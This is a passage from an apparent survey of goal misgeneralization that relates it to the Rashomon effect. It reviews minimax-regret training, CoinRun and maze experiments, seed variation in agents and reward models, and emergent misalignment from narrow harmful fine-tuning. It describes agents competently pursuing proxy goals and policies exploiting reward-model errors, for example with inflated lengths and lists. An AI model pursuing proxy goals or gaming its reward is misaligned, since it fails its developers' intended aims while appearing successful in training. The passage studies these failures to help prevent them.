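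A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so being optimal for some reward function does not distinguish one policy from another. Definitions of goal misgeneralization therefore have to restrict what counts as a goal. Langosco and colleagues use a prior over reward functions and the comparison with devices, while Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task on which the model is close to optimal.

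In goal misgeneralization, the developers know the reward function used to train the agent, but they cannot tell from the agent's behaviour in training which reward function will describe its behaviour in a new situation.

### Many mechanisms for one policy

A network that always moves right in the corridor might have learned only to step right, or it might detect the right-hand wall by its colour and move towards it. Both kinds of network take the same action in every cell, so they implement the same policy through different mechanisms.

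Gross and colleagues designed their taxi experiment to study this relation. They define a Rashomon set much more strictly than usual. All the policies in the set must come from the same training data, and any two must behave identically but differ internally on some measure that the researcher chooses. They treat the familiar case, in which several optimal policies take different actions, as a separate phenomenon.

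To compare behaviour, Gross and colleagues' software starts from the taxi's initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats. This produces a Markov chain, which lists the reachable states and the probability of each transition. Two policies behave identically if they have the same chain. To compare the policies internally, they measured how strongly a small change in each of ten inputs affected the network's output, and ranked the inputs by the size of that effect.

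The 82 policies that always completed five trips formed the largest of ten classes of behaviour. Gross and colleagues list 21 of the 82 that share a ranking of inputs by importance with at least one other policy, in nine groups. If that list is complete, the 82 policies had 70 different rankings. This count may overstate the variety of mechanisms, since a trivial change in the weights can reverse the order of two inputs of nearly equal importance.

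When the researchers added a single trip, two of the five policies they tested began to fail, completing the task with probabilities of 50% and 87.5%. The Markov chains covered only the states that the taxi could reach in five trips, and the policies must have chosen different actions in some states outside that set. Similarly, if someone swapped the colours of the end walls, one of the two corridor networks would still walk right and the other would walk left.

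Ngo and colleagues make a claim about mechanism when they describe policies that plan towards internally represented goals. Such a policy consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it, does not require such planning, so a network that has learned only to step right can exhibit it.

### Many policies with one training return

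Goal misgeneralization depends on this relation. A policy for the corridor specifies a move for each combination of inner cell and coin position. With three inner cells and two coin positions, there are six situations with two possible moves each, so there are 64 policies if the agent has no memory and never acts at random. A policy earns the full training return if it steps right from cells 3 and 4 when the coin is on the right. The other four moves don't affect that return, so 16 policies tie for best. At ε = 0, these 16 policies form the Rashomon set, and the Rashomon ratio is 25%.

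When the coin is on the left, 4 of the 16 policies fetch it, 4 walk to the right end, and 8 pace back and forth between two cells forever. The 8 pacing policies have lost their capability, and the 4 that walk to the right end show goal misgeneralization. A tie in training return is necessary, at least approximately, but not sufficient, because some of the tied policies must also be competent at a different goal.

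*Multiplicity over objectives* adds that condition to the earlier definition of underspecification. Let J_P(π) be a policy's expected return under the intended reward in training, and J_Q(π) its expected return under the same reward in the new situations. A training setup has multiplicity over objectives if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_P(π) and J_P(π′) are both within ε of the best possible,

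J_Q(π) − J_Q(π′) ≥ Δ, with Δ much larger than ε,

and, in the new situations, π is close to optimal for the intended reward while π′ is close to optimal for some other reward function R′. Here ε is a tolerance in return instead of loss. In the corridor ε is 0 and Δ is 0.9.

A setup can meet this definition even if every training run produces π. Goal misgeneralization occurs only when training returns a policy like π′. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive bias and random effects such as the starting weights, so the even split of 4 policies to 4 does not mean the two outcomes are equally likely.

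The policies' returns need not be exactly equal either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that a policy with a proxy goal can be approximately optimal if situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare in training. If the coin is on the left in 1% of training runs, a policy that always walks right has an expected return of 0.891, compared with 0.9 for one that always fetches the coin. Both policies are in the Rashomon set if ε is 0.01.

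## When a policy with the wrong goal is near-optimal in training

In the corridor, a policy that always walks right is nearly optimal if the coin is rarely on the left. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, proves a formal version of this observation and also proves that a different training criterion would exclude such policies.

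In this model, an agent faces one of a finite number of situations, each of which fixes the layout and starting point for a whole run. For example, one situation is a maze with its walls, mouse and cheese in particular places. The policy can see which situation it is in. Training and deployment draw situations from different distributions, and J_P(π) and J_Q(π) are again a policy's expected returns under the intended reward in training and deployment, respectively.

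Training has limited time and rarely finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues study every policy that comes close:

S(ε) = { π : J_P(π) ≥ max J_P − ε }.

This set has the form of a Rashomon set, with expected return in place of empirical risk and the best policy as the benchmark. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't call it one, but *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines a Rashomon set of policies by the same inequality.

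### Distinguishing situations

A situation is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, so training in it does not favor the intended goal over the proxy. A situation is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. The corridor is non-distinguishing when the coin is on the right, and C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9 when the coin is on the left.

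Let α be the share of C-distinguishing situations in training and β their share in deployment, with α less than β. The model assumes that all other situations are non-distinguishing, so it leaves out those where pursuing the proxy goal lowers performance on the true goal, but never by more than C. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

These definitions exclude the trivial goal whose reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for that goal, so a situation is non-distinguishing for it only if every policy is also optimal for the intended goal. But the definitions allow contrived goals, such as fetching the coin except in corridors with blue walls. If blue walls are rare in training, the theorem applies to this goal as much as to a natural one.

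### Why a wrong goal can survive training

The theorem applies to returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, then S(ε) contains a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return under the intended goal.

The proof builds this policy one situation at a time. In each C-distinguishing situation, the proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than C short of the optimum for the intended goal. Such a policy exists by definition. In every other situation, the proof uses any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal. A single policy can combine these pieces because it observes which situation it is in. The combined policy is optimal for the proxy goal in every situation, and therefore on average in deployment.

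In training, the combined policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations. It loses at most 1 in the others, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

max J_P − J_P(π) ≤ (1 − α)·0 + α·1 = α ≤ ε,

and the policy belongs to S(ε). In deployment, it again loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations but more than C in the others, so

max J_Q − J_Q(π) > (1 − β)·0 + β·C = βC.

Suppose that 1% of training situations and 95% of deployment situations are distinguishing, that C is 0.8, and that the tolerance ε is 0.02. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training, half the tolerance, but more than 0.76 in deployment. The same arithmetic applies to the bank's rare type of applicant.

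Including more distinguishing situations in training would exclude this policy from the Rashomon set. Its training loss is more than αC, so it leaves the set once α reaches ε/C, or 2.5% in the example. Policies that are wrong less often can remain. With α at 10%, a policy can pursue the proxy goal in a fifth of the distinguishing situations and still lose no more than 0.02. It would do badly in deployment if the situations in that fifth were common there. However large α is, a policy can also pursue the proxy goal in any situation that never occurs in training, because this does not increase its training loss.

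Measuring the size of S(ε) may not reveal that it contains policies with different goals. Shihab and colleagues describe each policy by its *occupancy*, the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. They count how many balls of radius 1 − γ are needed to cover the occupancies of all the near-optimal policies, where γ is the discount factor. If two policies differ only in distinguishing situations, their occupancies in training are at most α apart. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.01, one ball of radius 0.1 covers both, so the count can fail to separate a policy with the intended goal from one with the proxy goal.

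The bound βC is also a shortfall from the best possible return, so an agent with this shortfall may still be better than no agent. Marklund and colleagues measure how bad an outcome is on a scale that runs from the value without an agent down to the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In a world that people have improved, the lower end roughly corresponds to undoing those improvements. A shortfall of 0.76 does not determine where an agent falls on this scale.

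### Training against the worst case

The *regret* of a policy in situation s is the amount by which it falls short of the best return possible there:

G(π, s) = max J(π′, s) − J(π, s),

where J(π, s) is the policy's expected return in s under the intended reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training minimises the average regret over a fixed distribution. *Minimax regret* training adds an adversary, a procedure that searches for the distribution of situations with the highest expected regret for the current policy. The aim is a policy for which even this highest value is low. An ideal adversary can simply put all the probability on the policy's worst situation.

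Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε under any distribution over the same situations. As in the previous proof, optimal policies for each situation can be combined into one policy with zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every situation, and its average regret under any deployment distribution Q is also at most ε. Because one policy can be optimal everywhere, this average equals the shortfall in deployment, max J_Q − J_Q(π).

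The new criterion shrinks the Rashomon set by replacing one condition on an average with a condition on every situation:

| | Condition for membership | Theorem's wrong-goal policy, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Average regret in training at most ε | In the set: average regret at most 0.01 |
| Minimax regret | Regret at most ε in every situation | Excluded: regret above 0.8 in each distinguishing situation |

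Any policy that meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one, so the new set lies inside S(ε) for every training distribution over those situations. In the corridor, if the adversary can also move the coin to the left, only 4 of the 16 tied policies have zero regret, and the Rashomon ratio falls from 25% to 6.25%. Those 4 policies differ only in cells they never reach from cell 3, so they always behave alike. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of their theorem, that any policy that loses at most ε under every distribution belongs to the minimax regret set.

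The proof does not use the proxy goal. Minimax regret excludes policies with a wrong goal because it excludes every policy that does badly anywhere, including those that have only lost their capability. This makes the guarantee strong but the criterion harder to satisfy. A training run that brings average regret down to 0.02 might bring worst-case regret down only to 0.5, and the theorem would then allow a loss of 0.5 in deployment. The theorems do not account for how much training it takes to reach either set, so comparing the two sets at the same ε favours minimax regret.

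Maximising the worst-case return fails if some situations are hopeless. An adversary that minimises the return can choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. Every policy earns zero there, so every policy is optimal by this criterion. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents this way in cheese mazes, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection under most training mixtures, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Minimax regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze.

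*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applies the same criterion to prediction when the test distribution is an unknown reweighting of the training distribution. For the bank, this would mean comparing a model's loss on each possible mix of applicants with the lowest loss achievable on that mix. But reweighting cannot add a type of applicant that is missing from the bank's records.

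### A mouse, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three environments adapted from Langosco and colleagues. In each, a neural network controls a mouse in a maze of 13 by 13 cells with randomly placed walls. The table shows how the usual training mazes differ from the distinguishing ones, and roughly what share of the mazes had to be distinguishing for the mouse to reliably pursue the intended goal under ordinary training.

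| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual maze | Distinguishing maze | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

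The theory fits the keys environment only loosely, because returns in that environment can exceed 1 and whether a maze is distinguishing depends on its exact layout as well as the numbers of keys and chests.

For ordinary training, the researchers used domain randomization, which draws random mazes from a fixed mixture. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing mazes. When α was below the shares in the table, agents trained this way earned low returns in those mazes but did well in the usual ones. In the cheese environments, they reliably reached the corner or the dish instead, so they were still capable but pursued the proxy goal. In the keys environment, they carried more keys than they could use. The share needed depends on the task, since Langosco and colleagues had earlier found 2% sufficient in a different game.

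The alternative methods approximate minimax regret. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a collection of 4,096 mazes, continually replaces those where the agent's estimated regret is low, and trains the agent only on mazes from the collection. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the mazes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese or dish or changed the number of keys or chests, so ACCEL could produce more distinguishing mazes only by editing existing ones.

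Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing or estimating the best possible return in each maze. The researchers tried calculating this return exactly from the shortest paths, and also tried a practical estimate, the highest return the agent had ever earned in that maze.

The regret-based methods usually trained on distinguishing mazes far more often than they occurred in the original mixture. With the cheese in the corner, all of them worked at α = 1%, where random sampling failed. ACCEL with the exact value worked in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one maze in 100,000. The other combinations failed once distinguishing mazes became too rare.

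In the keys environment, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling. An agent seldom earns a high return by chance when only three chests are available, so its best result can be far below what is possible. The estimate then compares one poor result with another, and the estimated regret is small. The adversary therefore gained little by selecting the mazes that would have corrected the agent.

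The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time for the same number of training steps, because they also had to play through mazes to estimate regret. Giving random sampling more time reduced their advantage but didn't remove it. In the dish environment with α at 0.1%, random sampling gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when training continued beyond 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should lower ε. At smaller values of α, random sampling still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

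The agents could also be right in some distinguishing mazes and wrong in others. To check this, the researchers tested one trained agent per method with the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze. Agents trained with more advanced methods or larger values of α generally found the cheese in more positions, but some still failed in certain positions. An agent can have such failures and still earn a high average return in distinguishing mazes, as the calculation with α at 10% suggested.

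### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Both proofs assume that the policy can observe which situation it is in. Suppose instead that a prize worth 1 is behind one of two closed doors and the agent may open only one. The two situations look the same, so choosing a door at random minimizes worst-case regret, with a regret of 0.5 in each. Now add rooms with open doors, where the agent can see the prize. A policy that takes the prize only half the time in each of these rooms still has the lowest possible worst-case regret, although it could easily take the prize every time.

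Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by raising the limit on the loss from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest possible worst-case regret minus the lowest possible expected regret in deployment. If all rooms in deployment have open doors, g is 0.5 and the guarantee is weak. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding problem in training. Once the agent has reached its lowest worst-case regret, the adversary selects only situations where regret cannot fall, here the closed doors, and the agent stops improving elsewhere. The paper proposes refining the criterion, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that such a refinement could solve the problem.

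Minimax regret gives rare situations more influence, so the reward must also be right in them, where developers are least likely to have checked it. If a programming error rewards the right end of the corridor whenever the coin is on the left, a policy that correctly fetches the coin has a regret of 0.9 in those runs. The adversary would concentrate on them and train the agent to walk right. Under random sampling with α at 1%, the same error would reduce the correct policy's measured return by only 0.009, and that policy could still be near-optimal.

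The guarantee covers only situations that the adversary can produce. The bank's arrears policy failed when a new loan option arrived, and an adversary limited to the old options could not have revealed the problem. In the maze experiments, PLR and the main version of ACCEL could not help when α was zero, because there were no distinguishing mazes to find or copy. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it trained agents that pursued the intended goal even at α = 0. But to build such an editor, developers must already have allowed for the relevant change.

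The adversary still has to find the worst of the allowed situations. If it gets only within η of the highest expected regret, the limit on the loss rises to ε + η, and the failure with keys suggests that η can be large. In an example from Shihab and colleagues, each of M policies acts unusually on only one of M branches, and all of them earn the same return. An auditor who checks one state at a time needs at least 899 checks to identify with 90% probability which of 1,000 such policies it has. An adversary could face a similar difficulty if a policy's failures were isolated, with no sign of them in the surrounding situations. In the cheese environments the search was easier, because an agent that ignores the cheese does badly in many distinguishing mazes.

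Finally, the theorem about ordinary training does not account for inductive bias. It proves that S(ε) contains a policy with the wrong goal, not that training will return that policy. An experiment with the dish shows how much inductive bias matters. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object, but in the main experiments six identical grids marked the position of the dish and only one marked the cheese. With a single grid for the dish, even random sampling led fairly often to the intended goal at small values of α. The extra grids add no information, so they change neither α nor what a policy could in principle do. But they made the proxy goal easier to learn, and random sampling became much more likely to produce it. The regret-based methods were largely unaffected.

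Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found other regular biases. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that contained no other object. An agent that seeks crosses and one that seeks red things earn the same return in such mazes, so α is zero and the theorem allows either goal. When the agents had to choose between two objects, shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some pairs predicted which object an agent would prefer in about 90% of the others. Most of the agents had trained on two objects in succession, and what they learned to seek in the first stage still influenced their choices after the second. If the two objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of the stages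 could substantially change what the agent preferred.

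## Experiments in which identical training produces different goals

When training leaves the goal open, different seeds could produce agents that pursue different goals. In the first experiments on goal misgeneralization, however, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in modified video games and found that they pursued the same unintended goal across several seeds. Other researchers later retrained a simple maze agent hundreds of times and found differences between seeds. The reward models that developers use to train language models also differed between seeds.

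### The same wrong goal across seeds

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the run. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 different levels, so memorising a few routes would not have been enough. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The coin still had some effect on its behaviour, because the agent missed it less often than an agent unable to see it would have.

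Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. With 2% of levels changed, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of the available return, so ordinary training responded to a small loss.

A maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. In the original experiment, the mouse went to the usual corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept going to the corner until the region was quite large. This variation was probably less useful than the random coins because the cheese was still near the corner, so the mouse lost little by going there first.

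In the original keys-and-chests game, where only opening a chest earns a reward, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected every key before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already had.

These experiments demonstrate goal misgeneralization, but not a difference in goals between copies. The inductive bias of training led to the proxy each time.

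Two parts of a single CoinRun agent relied on different features, even though they learned from the same reward and shared most of their network. The *actor* chooses the agent's actions, and the *critic* estimates the future return. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 runs that reached it, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fits a goal of moving right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

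### One hundred copies of a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, since the training reward fits both.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the 89% is weak evidence of a preference for colour. The software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line in about half the levels but the gem in only about 20%. To make a fairer test, they built a smaller maze with pure colours and no dead ends. Training took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

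They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. The seed determined the starting weights and the training mazes, so the agents had different experiences under the same training procedure. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so any loss of capability was easy to detect. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of runs counted as a full preference.

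When agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, and several capable agents had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line while others preferred the gem, and most of them stayed capable.

The way a computer stores colour largely explains this. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, and an agent can find it using either. The table shows what each channel contains in the test mazes if the background is black.

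| Objects in the maze | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the gem over a red line, because the line does not appear in that channel. When both objects do appear there, they are equally bright and differ only in shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent then takes the line. The same agent can therefore seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in another.

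They tested this explanation with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. An agent's preference for green over red lines predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation implies, but accounted for only 56% of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

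Another result does not fit. A further 100 agents learned to reach a red line, which appears only in the red channel, on a black background. When they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel, they split roughly evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this. Some of these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might have deterred them, but this is only a guess.

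Nearly all the seeds produced agents that could solve the training mazes. With textured backgrounds, most agents preferred the gem to the red line, but the choice between the gem and the green line depended much more on the seed. The textures contained unequal amounts of each colour, and replacing them with black made the results for red and green lines much more alike. To predict how often each goal would arise, a developer would therefore have to consider the backgrounds as well as the reward and the seed.

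The experiment shows different goals in the behavioural sense, because capable agents trained by the same procedure reliably went to different objects. Much of the difference came from which colour channels the agents used. An agent that uses only the green channel has no information about a red line on a black background, so it has not weighed the line against the gem and rejected it.

### One agent in 512

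Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. A white line appears in the red, green and blue channels, which gives training more ways to solve the task. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test, and a third agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

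With 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, a search for unusual cases is almost certain to find some, and one apparent oddity was probably a statistical artefact. Agent-439's preference is harder to dismiss because it held across 1,000 mazes. How often training produces such an agent is very uncertain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even if the rate is exactly 1 in 512, a sample of 100 runs has an 82% chance of containing no such agent.

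### Predicting a goal from the training history

If small random differences largely determined an agent's goal, nobody could predict the goal from the training procedure alone. Brown and Young had some success making such predictions for the maze agents described in the previous section. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they could not measure the effect of the random seed directly.

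Their method, *latent policy gradients*, assigns a number to each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and a higher value makes the agent more likely to reach the object. Training on an object raises the numbers for its features until the object's value reaches a fixed level, V. In the full method, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

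A simplified example has all features starting at zero and gaining value equally fast.

| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | V/2 | 0 | V/2 |
| After further training on black crosses | V/2 | V/4 | 3V/4 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth V/2 because of its shape. The second stage adds only the remaining V/2, divided between black and cross. The agent therefore values red more than black, although its most recent training rewarded only black crosses. Reversing the stages would make it value black more than red.

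Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents. The method also predicted the preferences of agents trained on sequences left out of the fit, and did so better than a version that considered only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The success of these predictions suggests that random differences between runs did not dominate the agents' preferences, though it does not rule out rare cases like Agent-439. The numbers describe goals in the behavioural sense, as summaries of an agent's choices. The experiment does not show that the network itself stores such values.

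### Reward models that diverge when a policy learns from them

Developers of language models often cannot write down a reward function for good answers, so they train a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. Developers can then use these scores as the reward in further training of a language model. A simpler method, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

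In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the learned reward depends on the seed. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. As in the maze study, the pretraining seed changed both the data sample and the starting weights.

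The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, with 3 billion weights, they predicted which of two summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 new summaries, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the same one only 40% of the time, while two with the same pretraining seed agreed 57% of the time. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

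Each reward model also overrated the answers it selected. Choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 as scored by the reward model used to choose, by 1.96 as scored by models that shared its pretraining seed, and by 1.68 as scored by the others. Training a language model on the scores increased the disagreement further. Agreement fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak, because the trained model could then produce answers unlike any in the preference data.

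Some differences between reward models are harmless. The models learn from the formula

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)),

where r is the score and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question changes no difference and therefore no prediction. This is the representational unidentifiability that Amin and Singh described. It still causes trouble for anyone who wants the median or minimum of several models' scores, because each model may have added a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

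They then averaged the scores of reward models in groups of five, called *ensembles*, to see whether the errors would cancel. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model.

| | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
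| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. A separate language model that had not seen those data also rated single reward models significantly worse on both tasks. In its ratings, different pretraining seeds had a significant advantage over different fine-tuning seeds only for summaries.

The benefit was larger when a policy trained on the scores of small reward models. On the dialogue task, halving the penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the quality score from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model. With an ensemble of reward models pretrained from different seeds, the score fell only from 1.75 to 1.22.

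Ensembles could not correct errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue preference data were lists, but after training, lists made up roughly 50% of the answers from the ensemble and from three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it measured factual accuracy. These habits varied too little between seeds for the ensemble to correct them.

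This experiment shows different goals only in the sense of different reward functions used for training. It does not show goal misgeneralization. The failure is a misspecified reward for the policy and ordinary underspecification for the reward model.

Switching to a different pretrained model has a more systematic effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a reward model based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Llama favored variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. More generally, the Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma ones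 did, and words about relationships lower.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words. They also trained their own reward models with identical preference data and settings, and the difference persisted. So people's preferences did not fully determine the learned reward, which also depended predictably on the starting model. This evidence concerns scores for single words and does not show that language models trained on these rewards would pursue different goals.

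### Harmful fine-tuning and political opinions

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from a narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a bank's chatbot trained on examples of harmful financial advice could learn a narrow solution, giving harmful advice only about money, or a general one, giving it about everything. Both can fit the financial examples equally well, the same ambiguity as in CoinRun.

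The stability of the general solution remains disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment, but that the effect was highly sensitive to apparently minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. When lengths were equalised and meaning was preserved, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also reports only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the change. These results show differences in behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the model has acquired a lasting goal. The variation also came from the data, not from the seed.

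Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did repeat their training with different seeds. They fine-tuned three language models on survey questions to which the majority of Democrats and the majority of Republicans give different answers, and varied the share of training examples with the Democratic answer. Their agreement score is

n_D / (n_D + n_R),

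where n_D and n_R are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the Democratic and the Republican majority answer. Depending on the mixture of examples, one model's score ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

The seed mattered much less. Across three seeds with the same examples, the typical standard deviation of the score was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence of training methods. The seed determined the order of the examples, the starting values of the small set of weights added for fine-tuning, and the sampling of answers in methods that used it.

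This is only partly reassuring, because the repeated runs used the questions covered in training, where the data constrain the answers most. Two models with the same score can also disagree on many individual questions, just as two models with the same error rate can.

The score may not measure political values. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so that more Democratic examples led to more Republican answers. They suggest that the models had learned to prefer particular option numbers. Training did change the models' behaviour, but at least part of that change depended on how the questionnaire ordered its options.

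There is less evidence about pretraining, where the seed made more difference to reward models. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites repeated pretraining runs of small language models in which training was broadly stable, but a few runs were clear outliers. Those runs did not test values or goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that retraining the largest models hundreds of times would be infeasible. An oddity as rare as Agent-439's could therefore go unnoticed in those models.

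## Is goal misgeneralization a case of the Rashomon effect?

Some maze agents went to different objects after the same training, while copies of the CoinRun agent all ran to the end of the level. The argument that the Rashomon effect covers both results has three premises:

- Training restricts a policy only through its return in the training situations, and only to within ε.
- Some of the policies that satisfy this restriction competently pursue different goals in new situations.
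- The intended goal does not decide which of these policies training returns.

If all three are true, an agent with the wrong goal is simply one of many near-optimal policies that training could have returned.

Shah and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that goal misgeneralization arises because the feedback was "underspecified" rather than incorrect. They class goal misgeneralization as a subproblem of robustness, the general problem of models behaving badly in new conditions, and name underspecification as one description of that problem. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that training in CoinRun and the mazes left the relation between situations and rewards underspecified. Shihab and colleagues apply the term Rashomon set to near-optimal policies, but they study auditing, not goals. Combining these claims into one argument is an inference, and each premise needs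 testing.

### Disagreement in training is the wrong measure

Predictive multiplicity means conflicting predictions on the data at hand. Two near-perfect classifiers can disagree on very few of those examples, because discrepancy is at most ε plus twice the baseline's error rate. By this measure, any Rashomon effect among agents that have mastered their training levels would seem to be small.

That bound does not carry over to actions, because changing a good action may only lead to another good route, whereas changing a correct yes-or-no prediction always creates an error. Suppose a robot must reach a point ten cells to the right and ten cells up on an open grid. There are 184,756 shortest routes. A policy that goes right first and a policy that goes up first take different actions at all 20 steps, but both earn the maximum return and have the same goal. In the corridor, by contrast, the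 policy that fetches the coin and the policy that walks to the right end take identical actions in training but have different goals. Conflicting actions in training are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in goals.

Underspecification fits better, because it defines the set of good policies on one distribution and compares their behaviour on another. Ganesh and colleagues' general definition of multiplicity also allows this if the measure of difference is the return in new situations. The objection does not refute the premise, which does not require the policies to disagree in training.

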